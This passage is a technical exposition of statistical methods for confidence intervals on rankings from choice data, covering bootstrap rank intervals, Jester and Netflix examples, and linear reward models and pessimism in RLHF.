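Bonferroni's method covers the worst case for how the errors can combine. The errors here are correlated, because overestimating A's score raises the estimates of both A − B and A − C. Accounting for this lowers the multiplier in the example to about 2.34, which is still too large to separate A from B. No table gives the right multiplier for many items with overlapping choice sets, so Fan and colleagues estimate it from the data with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap.

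Their design has $L$ judgments of every choice set, so one can deal the judgments into $L$ rounds, each with one judgment of every set. By the earlier approximation $S_m/I_m$, round $\ell$ contributes about

$$e_{m\ell}\;=\;\frac{\text{picks of }m\text{ in round }\ell\;-\;\text{picks that the fitted scores predict}}{I_m}$$

to the error in the score of $m$. The procedure for the rank of item $m$ is then:

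1. Fit the scores and compute $e_{k\ell}$ for every item and every round.
2. Draw a random number $\omega_\ell$ from the standard normal distribution for each round.
3. Compute the largest standardised error among the differences that involve $m$:

$$G\;=\;\max_{k\neq m}\;\frac{\big|\sum_{\ell}\omega_\ell\,(e_{k\ell}-e_{m\ell})\big|}{\sqrt{1/I_k+1/I_m}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and take as the multiplier the value that 95% of the results stay below.
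5. Build an interval for each difference with this multiplier, and count those that exclude zero.

The random numbers simulate the chance variation that a new batch of raters would bring. They change the size and direction of each round's deviations but preserve how the items' errors vary together. This method requires little computation because it fits the model only once. For the ranks of several items at once, step 3 takes the maximum over all of them.

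The method's main weakness is that it estimates how much the picks vary by comparing rounds. With a single round it fails, because the MLE makes observed and predicted picks equal for every item, so every $e_{m1}$ and the multiplier would be zero. The proof requires $L$ to grow faster than some power of $\log n$. A typical RLHF dataset can't meet this condition because it has one rater per screen, though elections and film rankings can.

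### Why the rank intervals cover too often

Fan and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 simulated items in sets of three, with scores falling from 4 to about 2 in steps of 1/30. Each sampled set had 80 judgments, for a total of about 137,000 at the lowest sampling probability, $p=0.05$. They computed an interval for the rank of the tenth item in each of 500 simulated datasets and compared it with a Bonferroni-type interval by Gao and colleagues. Length in the table is the interval's upper end minus its lower end.

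| $p$ | Coverage, all score differences | Coverage, rank | Mean length, bootstrap | Mean length, Bonferroni type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 5.59 | 10.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 3.60 | 6.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 2.89 | 5.48 |

The comparison of lengths overstates the bootstrap's advantage. Gao and colleagues' formula allows for the error in each competitor's score with a multiplier of $(1+c_0)\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $c_0$ can be any positive constant. The lengths in the last column use $c_0=1$, which makes the multiplier about twice as large as it is when $c_0$ is close to zero. With $c_0$ close to zero, the standard errors in this design imply a mean length of about 6 at $p=0.05$, so the bootstrap intervals are still narrower, but by less than half.

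The score intervals cover the true scores at the nominal rate, while the rank interval contained the true rank in all 500 datasets. Fan and colleagues attribute the rank interval's higher coverage to ranks being whole numbers. More specifically, two safety margins can keep the rank interval correct even when a score interval is wrong.

An interval for a score difference can miss the true difference without making the rank interval miss the true rank, for two reasons. First, the difference interval can still have the right sign or include zero. The tenth item leads the eleventh by 0.033, the standard error of that difference is about 0.035, and the simultaneous interval extends about 0.11 to each side of the estimate. The estimate would have to be off by more than 0.14, or four standard errors, to rank the eleventh item above the tenth by mistake. Second, one wrong sign is usually not enough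 to make the rank interval miss. Nine items rank above the tenth, but the difference intervals typically confirm only about six of them. Wrongly counting one more item would raise the lower end of the rank interval from 7 to 8, and the interval would still contain 10.

Both margins shrink when the item being ranked is truly first but leads many others by a tiny amount. Wrongly concluding that even one other item is better then moves the lower end of the interval to 2, which excludes the true rank. Researchers don't know in advance whether this is the case, so they can't simply use a smaller multiplier to trade the surplus coverage for narrower intervals.

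### Testing for the top K

Often the exact rank matters less than whether an item is among the best $K$. This depends only on the lower end of the rank interval, so Fan and colleagues use one-sided confidence bounds, with a slightly smaller multiplier. They reject the hypothesis that item $m$ is in the top $K$ if the bounds place at least $K$ other items above it.

In the same simulated design with $K=10$, the test never rejected an item in the top ten. At $p=0.05$, it rejected the eleventh item in 0.8% of datasets, the thirteenth in 44% and the fifteenth in 99%. Tripling the number of judgments raised the rejection rate to 98% for the thirteenth item but only to 9% for the eleventh, which would lose a direct comparison with the tenth just 50.8% of the time.

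We can conclude that an item is in the top $K$ only if the upper end of its two-sided rank interval is at most $K$. Failing to reject the hypothesis that it is in the top $K$ isn't enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses this interval rule and the rejection test to sort language models into those certainly in the top $K$, those certainly out, and those that could be either given the data.

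An employer or a university may instead want a shortlist that is sure to include all $K$ best candidates. The shortlist consists of every item that has fewer than $K$ others confidently ranked above it. Since a mistake about any item could make the shortlist wrong, the bounds must hold simultaneously for all items. In the simulations, a shortlist for the top 5 had 8.8 items on average at $p=0.05$ and 7.0 at $p=0.15$, and it always contained the true top 5. The shortlist can leave out an item but include one with a lower estimated score if the lower score is estimated less precisely. For employers who must admit candidates strictly in order of their estimated scores, Fan and colleagues give a variant that uses the same margin for every difference between scores.

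### The Jester jokes

The Jester dataset contains ratings of 100 jokes by 73,421 users. Fan and colleagues used only the 14,116 users who rated every joke. They included each possible set of three jokes with probability 0.05, drew 80 users at random for each included set, and counted each user's highest-rated joke in the set as that user's top choice. This gives about 8,100 sets and 647,000 top choices.

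| Estimated rank | Score | Bootstrap interval | Bonferroni-type interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 9 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 11 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 4 to 11 | 3 to 14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 8 to 12 | 4 to 16 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 10 to 16 | 9 to 21 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 11 to 16 | 10 to 21 |

Two jokes are clearly ahead of the other 98, but the data don't show which of the two is better. Their scores differ by 0.04, which means that about 51% of people would prefer the leader. Below them is a group of jokes with almost equal scores, and the true rank of the third joke could be anywhere from third to eighth. The test for the top 3 rules out every listed joke from seventh place down, and the test for the top 10 rules out every listed joke from twelfth place down. A shortlist must include the first nine jokes to contain all of the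 true top 5 with 95% confidence.

The study derived each choice among three jokes from ratings that users gave to one joke at a time, and a person who reads three jokes side by side might choose differently. The users who rated all 100 jokes are only 19% of the total, and their taste may not be typical.

Deriving the choices from ratings also affects the intervals. Each user supplied about 46 of the top choices on average, all from a single set of ratings. Because the researchers drew users at random for every set of jokes, the choices are nearly independent as a sample from these 14,116 people, and the intervals are for the ranking among them. The intervals don't include the variation from choosing a different 14,116 people, whose tastes would differ somewhat. That variation has a standard error of up to about 0.017 for the log-odds between two jokes, compared with about 0.022 for a score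 difference in the fit. Including both sources of error would make the intervals roughly a quarter wider.

Fan and colleagues also varied the size of the sets from two to six jokes while keeping the number of sets at about 1,450. For joke number 10 in the collection, the rank interval was 24 to 51 with pairs and 24 to 43 with sets of six. One pick among $M$ evenly matched items has total information $(M-1)/M$, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.83 for six items. Larger sets therefore give more information per pick, but less per joke the rater reads.

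The ranks also changed with the size of the sets. In runs with more data, joke 30 had a rank interval of 83 to 87 with sets of three and 88 to 94 with sets of five. For joke 70, the intervals were 68 to 75 and 76 to 79. Under the Plackett-Luce model, an item's rank doesn't depend on the size of the sets. If anything, these intervals contain the true rank more often than they should, so the lack of overlap for both jokes is good evidence that the model doesn't fit the Jester ratings exactly. One possible reason is that some jokes mildly amuse many people but are almost nobody's favourite. Such a joke wins a fair number of comparisons against one or two others but does badly against four.

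### Sets of mixed size that only one person judged

The spectral method in the later paper by Fan and colleagues turns the judgments into a random walk among the items. It doesn't require repeated judgments or sets of equal size. The paper's small example has five products and seven customers.

| Customer | Products on offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 5 | 2 |
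| 4 | 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4, 5 | 5 |

The walk moves from losers to winners. Product 4 lost to product 3 with the first customer, to product 1 with the sixth and to product 5 with the seventh. The walk moves from product 4 to each of these with probability 1/6 and stays at product 4 with probability 1/2. The 6 is a constant large enough to keep all the probabilities valid. In the long run the walk spends 44% of its time at product 3, 30% at product 2, 11% each at products 1 and 4, and 4% at product 5. Product 3 ranks first although only one customer chose it, because that customer preferred it to three other products.

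In general, if $c_l$ is the top choice from set $A_l$, the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

$$P_{ij}\;=\;\frac1d\sum_{l:\;i,j\in A_l,\;c_l=j}\frac{1}{f(A_l)},$$

where $d$ is the constant and $f$ is a weight. The estimated scores are the logarithms of the long-run shares of time, shifted to average zero.

To see why this works, suppose that the shares are proportional to $e^{\theta}$. The expected flow from $i$ to $j$ through a set is then proportional to

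$$e^{\theta_i}\cdot\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k\in A_l}e^{\theta_k}}\cdot\frac1{f(A_l)},$$

and exchanging $i$ and $j$ doesn't change it. The flows in the two directions cancel for every pair, so the shares remain constant. For the 100 judgments of A, B and C, the walk spends exactly 50%, 30% and 20% of its time at the three items, in agreement with the MLE.

The weight $f$ affects only the precision of the method, not what it estimates. The variance is smallest when $f(A_l)$ is proportional to the sum of $e^{\theta_k}$ over the set, which depends on the unknown scores. Fan and colleagues therefore run the method twice, first using the number of items in the set as the weight and then using weights calculated from the first estimates. They prove that the second run is as precise as the MLE if the weights are calculated from a small, separate part of the data, because weights from the same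 judgments would depend on the outcomes. In their own analyses, they used all the data in both runs and found that this worked well.

The weights matter more for some items than for others. In simulations with 50 items and 12,000 judgments, the ideal weights reduced the mean length of the rank interval from 17.5 to 14.1 for the thirtieth item, but only from 6.4 to 6.3 for the eighth.

For a fixed collection of sets, the theory requires a connected comparison graph in which all items have judgment counts of the same order. The judgments must also be spread widely enough that, up to constants, each item's total is much larger than $\sqrt{n\log n}$ times the largest number of judgments that any two items share. For 100 items this factor is about 21, while perfectly even sets of three give a ratio of total to shared judgments of about 50. A further condition on the graph's eigenvalues rules out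 groups of items with only weak links to the rest. If the sets are a uniform random sample, a factor of order $\log n$ is enough for the scores to be asymptotically normal.

The only change to the bootstrap is that each judgment, rather than each round, gets its own random number, so the method no longer needs repeated judgments of the same set. In the simulations, which used sets of two to five items and showed the best items more often, coverage was between 0.950 and 0.968 for score differences and again 1.000 for ranks.

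Fan and colleagues applied the method to 163,759 top choices by Netflix users, each among three or four titles, to rank 196 films and television series. *The Silence of the Lambs* is first, with a rank interval of 1 to 1. Further down, the width of the interval depends heavily on how often a title appeared. *Jaws*, with 8,383 appearances, has an estimated rank of 16 and an interval of 13 to 25, while a season of *Sex and the City*, with 532 appearances, has an estimated rank of 15 and an interval of 11 to 30. The shortlist for the top 10 includes that season and *High Noon* but not the first Harry Potter film, which has a higher estimated score than either. The Harry Potter film appeared more often, so its estimate is precise enough to rule it out.

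The same intervals can show whether a ranking has changed between two datasets. If an item's rank intervals from the two datasets don't overlap, the researcher concludes that its rank has changed. Fan and colleagues compared 33 statistics journals in two periods, treating a citation as a vote by the citing journal for the cited one. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* rose from a rank between 14 and 25 in 2006–2010 to one between 5 and 7 in 2011–2015. The researchers also computed a shortlist for the top seven in each period. If the top seven had stayed the same, both shortlists should contain all seven journals, but they shared only six. With 95% confidence for each period, the error rate of such a comparison is at most 10%.

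### Rank sets without a large-sample approximation

All these methods rely on normal approximations, which may be poor when there are few judgments. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method for a single choice set, developed to rank political parties by their support in surveys. As Chandra and Xie describe it, the method tests each pair of items using only the respondents who chose one of the two. In the running example, 80 raters picked A or B. If the two were equally popular, A would get 50 or more of those picks with a probability of about 0.017. This is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.008, for testing three pairs in two directions, so the order of A and B remains unresolved and the rank intervals are the same as before. In simulations modelled on an Australian election survey, the exact confidence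 sets often did better than bootstrap sets. But the number of tests grows with the square of the number of items, and the method doesn't combine overlapping choice sets.

In a December 2025 paper, Chandra and Xie aim for the same guarantee in a much wider class of models. They treat each top choice as the result of drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Each item occupies a segment of a line of length 1, with a length equal to its choice probability, and the chosen item is the one whose segment contains the number. We don't know the numbers behind the raters' real choices, but we know their distribution. Suppose A's segment comes first on the line and 50 of 100 raters pick A. Then the 50 smallest numbers fell in A's segment. The 50th smallest of 100 random numbers lies between 0.40 and 0.59 with 95% probability, so A's choice probability should be in about that range.

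The full method defines a region that contains the whole series with 95% probability. It then collects every ranking that is consistent with the observed choices under at least one series in the region. If the real series is in the region, the true ranking is in the collection, so coverage is at least 95% for any number of judgments.

Chandra and Xie compared their confidence sets with the bootstrap on ten Jester jokes, using all 120 possible groups of three jokes and 2,000 simulated series. With choices from 10 users, their rank intervals have a mean length of 4.6, compared with 6.0 for the bootstrap. With 80 users, the mean lengths are 0.8 and 2.0, respectively.

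These gains may not be real. The region for top choices keeps each of the sorted random numbers within its own 95% range. The probability that all of them stay within their ranges at once is lower than 95%, and the theorem guarantees only that lower probability. With 80 users, the new method assigns rank 2 to joke 5 and rank 3 to joke 19 with no uncertainty, although their scores differ by only 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.05. Even an ordinary 95% interval for this one difference would include zero. Chandra and Xie's simulations check the coverage for other models but not for top choices. The 1,200 choices in the smaller dataset also all come from the ratings of 10 people, but both methods treat them as independent.

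In the models where the simulations checked coverage, the guarantee made the intervals wide. For 16 populations ranked by a quantile, with 100 observations each, the average coverage was 98.3% and the mean length was 9.4 out of a possible 15.

Computation is also a problem. Ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings, and searching all rankings of 100 items is infeasible. For larger problems, Chandra and Xie therefore consider only rankings that simulated noise produces and that reverse no more than a set share of the estimated pairwise orders. The results are sensitive to this limit. In an example with data from 78 hospitals, a limit of 4% rejected all 10,000 simulated rankings, 9.5% accepted 8,412, and 12.6% accepted them all. No two accepted rankings were the same. The guarantee for the reduced search holds only if at least one simulated ranking matches the true one exactly. Since 10,000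 draws produced no repeats, a match is very unlikely without far more draws.

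## From item scores to a reward function: the linear model of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

The methods for jokes and films need items that recur across choice sets. In RLHF, choice sets for different prompts have no responses in common, so the comparison graph splits into thousands of disconnected components, one for each screen. With only one pick per component, the scores have no finite estimate. Judgments of other screens only add new components, so they cannot narrow the interval for an individual response's score.

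Reward models therefore share information through features, as McFadden did for trains and buses. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers that describes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $w$ be a list of weights:

$$r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Every screen now provides evidence about the same $w$. The features usually come from the last hidden layer of a language model that has processed the prompt and the response. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

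Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, developed the theory of this model for RLHF. They assume that $\phi$ is known and fixed, so they estimate only $w$ from the data. Developers often train the deeper layers too, which changes the features during the fit.

### The likelihood in terms of features

With choice sets $A_l$ and top choices $c_l$ as before, write $\phi_k$ for the features of response $k$. Substituting $w^\top\phi_k$ for the score $\theta_k$ gives the log-likelihood

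$$\ell(w)=\sum_l\Big[w^\top\phi_{c_l}-\log\sum_{k\in A_l}e^{w^\top\phi_k}\Big].$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell(w)=\sum_l\big(\phi_{c_l}-\bar\phi_l\big),\qquad \bar\phi_l=\sum_{k\in A_l}P_l(k)\,\phi_k.$$

Here $\bar\phi_l$ is the average of the features of the responses on the screen, weighted by their choice probabilities. At the MLE, the sum of the picked responses' features equals the sum the model predicts. If raters pick cheerful responses more often than the current weights imply, the weight on cheerfulness has to rise.

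Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the information:

$$I(w)=\sum_l\sum_{k\in A_l}P_l(k)\,(\phi_k-\bar\phi_l)(\phi_k-\bar\phi_l)^\top.$$

Each screen contributes the covariance matrix of its features under the choice probabilities. For a pair with feature difference $d$, this is $P(1-P)\,dd^\top$. As with item scores, the picks don't appear in the formula. If every item has its own indicator feature, the matrix is the same as the earlier one.

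Suppose cheerfulness is one of the features, with values 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four continuations about Nora, and its weight is 0.5. The scores are then 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5, as before. The cheerfulness of a pick has mean 1.08 and variance 1.02, so one judgment of this screen adds 1.02 to the information about the weight.

A feature with the same value for all responses to a prompt does not vary within any screen, so its weight cannot be identified from the choices. Similarly, the item scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant.

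### An interval for a reward difference

Let $V$ be the inverse of the information matrix at the estimate $\hat w$, and let $d=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ for two responses to the same prompt. The estimated reward difference is $d^\top\hat w$ and its variance is $d^\top V d$, so the 95% interval is

$$d^\top\hat w\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{d^\top V d}.$$

Neither response needs to have appeared in the training data.

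Add length, in hundreds of words, as a second feature. Suppose there are 1,000 screens that each say as much about cheerfulness as the Nora screen does, but the responses on a screen differ in length by only about ten words, a variance of 0.01. If length and cheerfulness are uncorrelated, the information is about 1,020 for the weight on cheerfulness and 10 for the weight on length. For two new responses that differ by 2 points of cheerfulness and not at all in length, the standard error of the reward difference is 0.06. If one of them is also 300 words longer, the standard error is

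$$\sqrt{2^2/1020+3^2/10}=0.95,$$

fifteen times as large. Raters never saw length vary enough to reveal how much they care about it, and the new pair multiplies that ignorance by 3.

This is why a response unlike the training data gets a wide interval. The interval widens with the size of the difference in features, especially in directions in which responses on the same screen seldom differed. The variance is infinite in any direction in which they never differed. But if a response is unusual in a way that $\phi$ doesn't record, its interval can be narrow and wrong. The formula also assumes that the reward is still linear in length at 300 words, although the raters' picks only tested differences of about ten words.

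With thousands of features, even responses in the training data have wide intervals. For $n$ pairwise comparisons and $q$ features, the average of $P(1-P)\,d^\top Vd$ over the training pairs is exactly $q/n$. Since $P(1-P)$ is at most 0.25, the average variance of a reward difference is at least $4q/n$. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, this lower bound is 0.33, or a standard error of 0.57. For a pair with that standard error and an estimated difference of zero, the 95% interval for the choice probability would run from 25% to 75%.

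With fewer comparisons than features, a finite MLE generally doesn't exist, because some weight vector gives every chosen item the highest score in its comparison, and doubling that vector always raises the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the length of $w$.

### Pairs, top choices and rankings

The information formula also allows a comparison of labelling formats. Suppose all scores are equal and the responses' features are independent draws with covariance matrix $S$. The expected information per judgment is then a number times $S$. For a top choice among $M$ responses, it is the expected covariance of $M$ draws around their own mean:

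$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,S.$$

The factor is the same as for the Jester jokes: 0.5 for a pair and, for a best-of-four choice, 0.75. For a full ranking, the terms for its successive top choices add up:

$$\sum_{m=2}^{M}\frac{m-1}{m}\,S=(M-H_M)\,S,\qquad H_M=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M.$$

For four responses this is about $1.92\,S$.

| Responses shown | Top choice | Full ranking | Full ranking, fitted as pairs |
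|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 5.40 |

A top choice provides at most twice the information of a pairwise comparison, however many responses the rater sees, but rankings have no such limit. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same pattern when searching for a near-best item. If raters rank their top $m$ items instead of naming only the best, the number of judgments required falls by a factor of about $m$.

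As with the jokes, though, larger sets give less information per item read. Each response contributes 0.25 in a pair but only 0.19 in a best-of-four choice. Best-of-four saves time on prompts, since the rater reads one prompt for four responses instead of two, but it gives more information per minute only if the prompt takes longer to read than two responses do. Pairs are therefore better for short questions with long answers when the rater names only the best response.

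A ranking of four is worth 2.56 times as much as the top choice from the same screen, so ranking is the better use of time unless it takes more than 2.56 times as long, which it probably doesn't. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds on average, and 455 when annotators also marked passages they liked and disliked. Most of the time evidently went into reading and thinking, and further judgments about the same texts took little extra time. This is only indirect evidence, because ranking is a different task from marking passages. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports that, in simulated driving and lunar-lander tasks, rankings of three options taught a reward function as well as top choices from five did. By the formulas above, the rankings should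 do somewhat better, with 1.17 against 0.80.

The case for rankings depends on raters choosing third place as carefully as first, because the Plackett-Luce model assumes the same noise at every step. If raters instead chose the best of four as the model describes and ordered the other three at random, then for small score differences the fitted weights would converge to 0.75/1.92, or 39%, of their true values. The confidence intervals would narrow around these wrong values. An analyst can check for this problem by fitting the first picks and the later picks separately and comparing the weights. Long lists make careless later picks more likely, and Zhu and colleagues cite psychological work that recommends asking people to compare no more than seven options.

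### Splitting rankings into pairs

The last column of the table shows a common shortcut, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A ranking of four items implies six pairwise results, and the shortcut is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on reward learning for robots, notes that this "rank-breaking" keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

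Zhu and colleagues prove that the weights from both methods converge to the true weights if the Plackett-Luce model holds, and they give the large-sample variance of each. For the MLE on full rankings, the variance is the inverse of the Fisher information. For the split version, it is $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the function that the fit maximises and $J$ is the variance of its gradient. $H$ and $J$ differ because the six pairwise results from one ranking are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

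For the general conclusion that the MLE is more efficient, they rely on a classical theorem and don't calculate how much the split loses. At equal scores the calculation is short. $H$ is $\tfrac{M(M-1)}{4}S$ and $J$ is $\tfrac{M(M^2-1)}{12}S$, so the split ranking is worth

$$H J^{-1}H=\frac{3M(M-1)}{4(M+1)}\,S.$$

Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore loses 6% of the information for four responses and 12.5% for nine, and the loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. A developer who finds pairs more convenient loses little by using them when there are only four responses. The paper's simulations used three random features, rankings of four or nine responses, and between 10 and 500 samples. Both methods converged, but the MLE had the smaller error and the gap was larger for nine responses, which agrees with the calculated losses.

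The appendix gives the correct Fisher information for their variance formula. The version in Theorem 4.3 lacks a factor of ½, so it counts every pair of responses twice. Nominal 95% intervals calculated from it would have about 83% coverage.

Top choices can also be used to train a policy directly, without a separate reward model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend Direct Preference Optimization, which treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Putting this expression into the top-choice formula gives a loss for best-of-$M$ data, and a product of such terms handles a ranking of the top $k$. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the approach consistently outperformed the baselines on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The version they single out for its results replaces Plackett-Luce with a Mallows-type model, which uses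 only the order of the responses and not the size of the score gaps. Although it works well for ranked data, it is awkward for confidence intervals because it has no score differences to put an interval around.

### Guarantees for finite samples

The variance formulas are for large samples. Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for any sample size. For pairs with feature differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$, define

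$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_id_i^\top,\qquad \|u\|_{\Sigma}^2=u^\top\Sigma u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u^\top d_i)^2.$$

With $u=\hat w-w^*$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector, this is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the training pairs. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda \mathrm{Id}}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{q+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

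Here $B$ is the maximum length of $w$, $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the left-hand matrix invertible. If the comparisons cover every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero. The squared error then scales as $q/n$, which agrees with the large-sample calculation.

The bound shows how the error scales, but one can't calculate an interval from it because the constant $C$ is unspecified. The bound also depends on $\gamma$, the smallest value of $P(1-P)$ that the assumptions allow. If rewards may differ by up to four points, $\gamma$ is 0.018 instead of 0.25, its value for evenly matched responses. This makes the bound 14 times as large, even if nearly all the real pairs are evenly matched.

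For rankings of $K$ responses, the bound for the MLE has a factor of $K^4$ under the root that the bound for split pairs lacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose proof, which must be right, since a longer ranking contains more information. The difference between the bounds is therefore not a reason to split rankings into pairs.

These theorems cover pairs and full rankings. Top choices appear later in the same paper as a case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher infers the reward from an expert's actions. If the expert picks one of the available actions with probability proportional to $e^{w^\top\phi}$, the likelihood is the same as for a rater who picks one response from those shown, and Lemma 6.3 gives an error bound of the same form.

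If the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, their bound has an additional term for the curvature, and this term doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. Whether a better proof could remove it is an open question.

### When the highest estimate is the least reliable

Optimisation favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses where this makes the MLE fail however many comparisons there are. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and the third feature is zero for all four responses.

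| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n$ |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

Raters compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons. These responses differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of its weight becomes precise as $n$ grows. Only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first weight. Response 3 is better, but under the Bradley-Terry model the rater picks response 2 with probability 0.27. If the rater picks response 2, the MLE makes the first weight positive, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward chooses response 1, which is worse than response 4 by one point. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 cannot correct this mistake. The expected loss stays close to 0.27 for large $n$, above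 the theorem's lower bound of 0.1.

The error in Lemma 3.1 still shrinks as stated, because it is an average over the training comparisons and only one of those involves the badly estimated weight.

The remedy is pessimism. Instead of the estimated reward, the developer maximises the lowest reward that is still plausible. Let $\Theta$ be the set of weights that satisfy the inequality in Lemma 3.1, an ellipsoid around $\hat w$ that contains $w^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and write $f$ for the right-hand side. For a policy $\pi$ with average features $\phi_\pi$, the pessimistic value is

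$$\min_{w\in\Theta}\,w^\top(\phi_\pi-v)\;=\;\hat w^\top(\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda \mathrm{Id})^{-1}},$$

which is the estimate minus the half-width of its interval. The reference vector $v$ is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. Without it, a feature that all responses share could make every policy look infinitely uncertain. A sensible $v$ is the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

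In the example, if response 3 is the reference, response 1's lead over it depends on the weight that only one comparison measured, and the penalty is larger than this lead. Response 4's lead depends only on the second weight, although no rater saw response 4. With an ordinary 95% interval, it takes about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish this lead of 0.1 from zero. Until then, the pessimistic policy may choose response 3, for a loss of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example 100 times at each of several sample sizes up to 500. As the sample size grew, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank, but the plain policy's loss did not go away.

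The general guarantee has a short proof. If $\Theta$ contains the true weights, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Its loss is therefore at most the gap between the true and the pessimistic value of $\pi^*$:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2f\,\|\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda \mathrm{Id})^{-1}}.$$

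The coverage assumption is that the last factor stays bounded as the data grow. In the example, it is about 1. The comparisons must provide enough information about how the best policy differs from the reference, but they needn't cover bad responses, because the pessimistic method avoids responses whose rewards are too uncertain. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

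Applied as stated, the method is too cautious for a large reward model. $\Theta$ has to be valid in every direction at once, since the policy could end up anywhere. In large samples, a 95% ellipsoid for $q$ weights extends $\sqrt{\chi^2_{q,\,0.95}}$ standard errors from the estimate in each direction. For 4,096 features, that is 65 standard errors instead of 1.96. With the standard error of 0.57 from the earlier calculation, the penalty would be 37 points of reward, and almost no policy could beat the reference. In practice one has to choose a smaller multiplier, so the guarantee no longer applies.

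### Is the KL penalty enough?

The policy in the example maximises the estimated reward alone, but RLHF normally includes the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as a form of pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the plain MLE is sufficient when the penalty is included.

The proof uses the penalty's limit on how far any optimal policy can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon$, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ as in the usual theory without the penalty.

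This doesn't contradict the four-response example, because the coverage assumptions differ. Wu and colleagues require the data to include every pair of responses that the reference policy could produce, in reasonable proportion to its probability. Response 4 never appears in the example's data, so their theorem doesn't apply. The penalty alone wouldn't fix the policy in this example. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta=1$ and the bound of 2 that Zhu and colleagues place on the length of $w$, one unlucky pick leads to a policy with an average true reward of about −0.74, which is worse than the −0.45 from choosing at random.

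The required sample size also grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.2 multiplies it by about 15,000. The guarantee is strongest when the policy barely changes, which is also when errors in the reward matter least. Wu and colleagues used $\beta=1$, five-dimensional features and six responses in their experiments, and collected data during training, so their experiments don't test a fixed dataset with gaps.

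*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a more direct test, using a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Optimising an ordinary reward model without the KL penalty produced a policy that was far from the reference and performed badly. With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty was unnecessary, and adding it ruled out some good policies. Pessimism can therefore work in a neural network. But this model's pessimism did not come from the ellipsoid above, so its success is not evidence that the linear intervals are accurate.

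### Choosing which comparisons to collect

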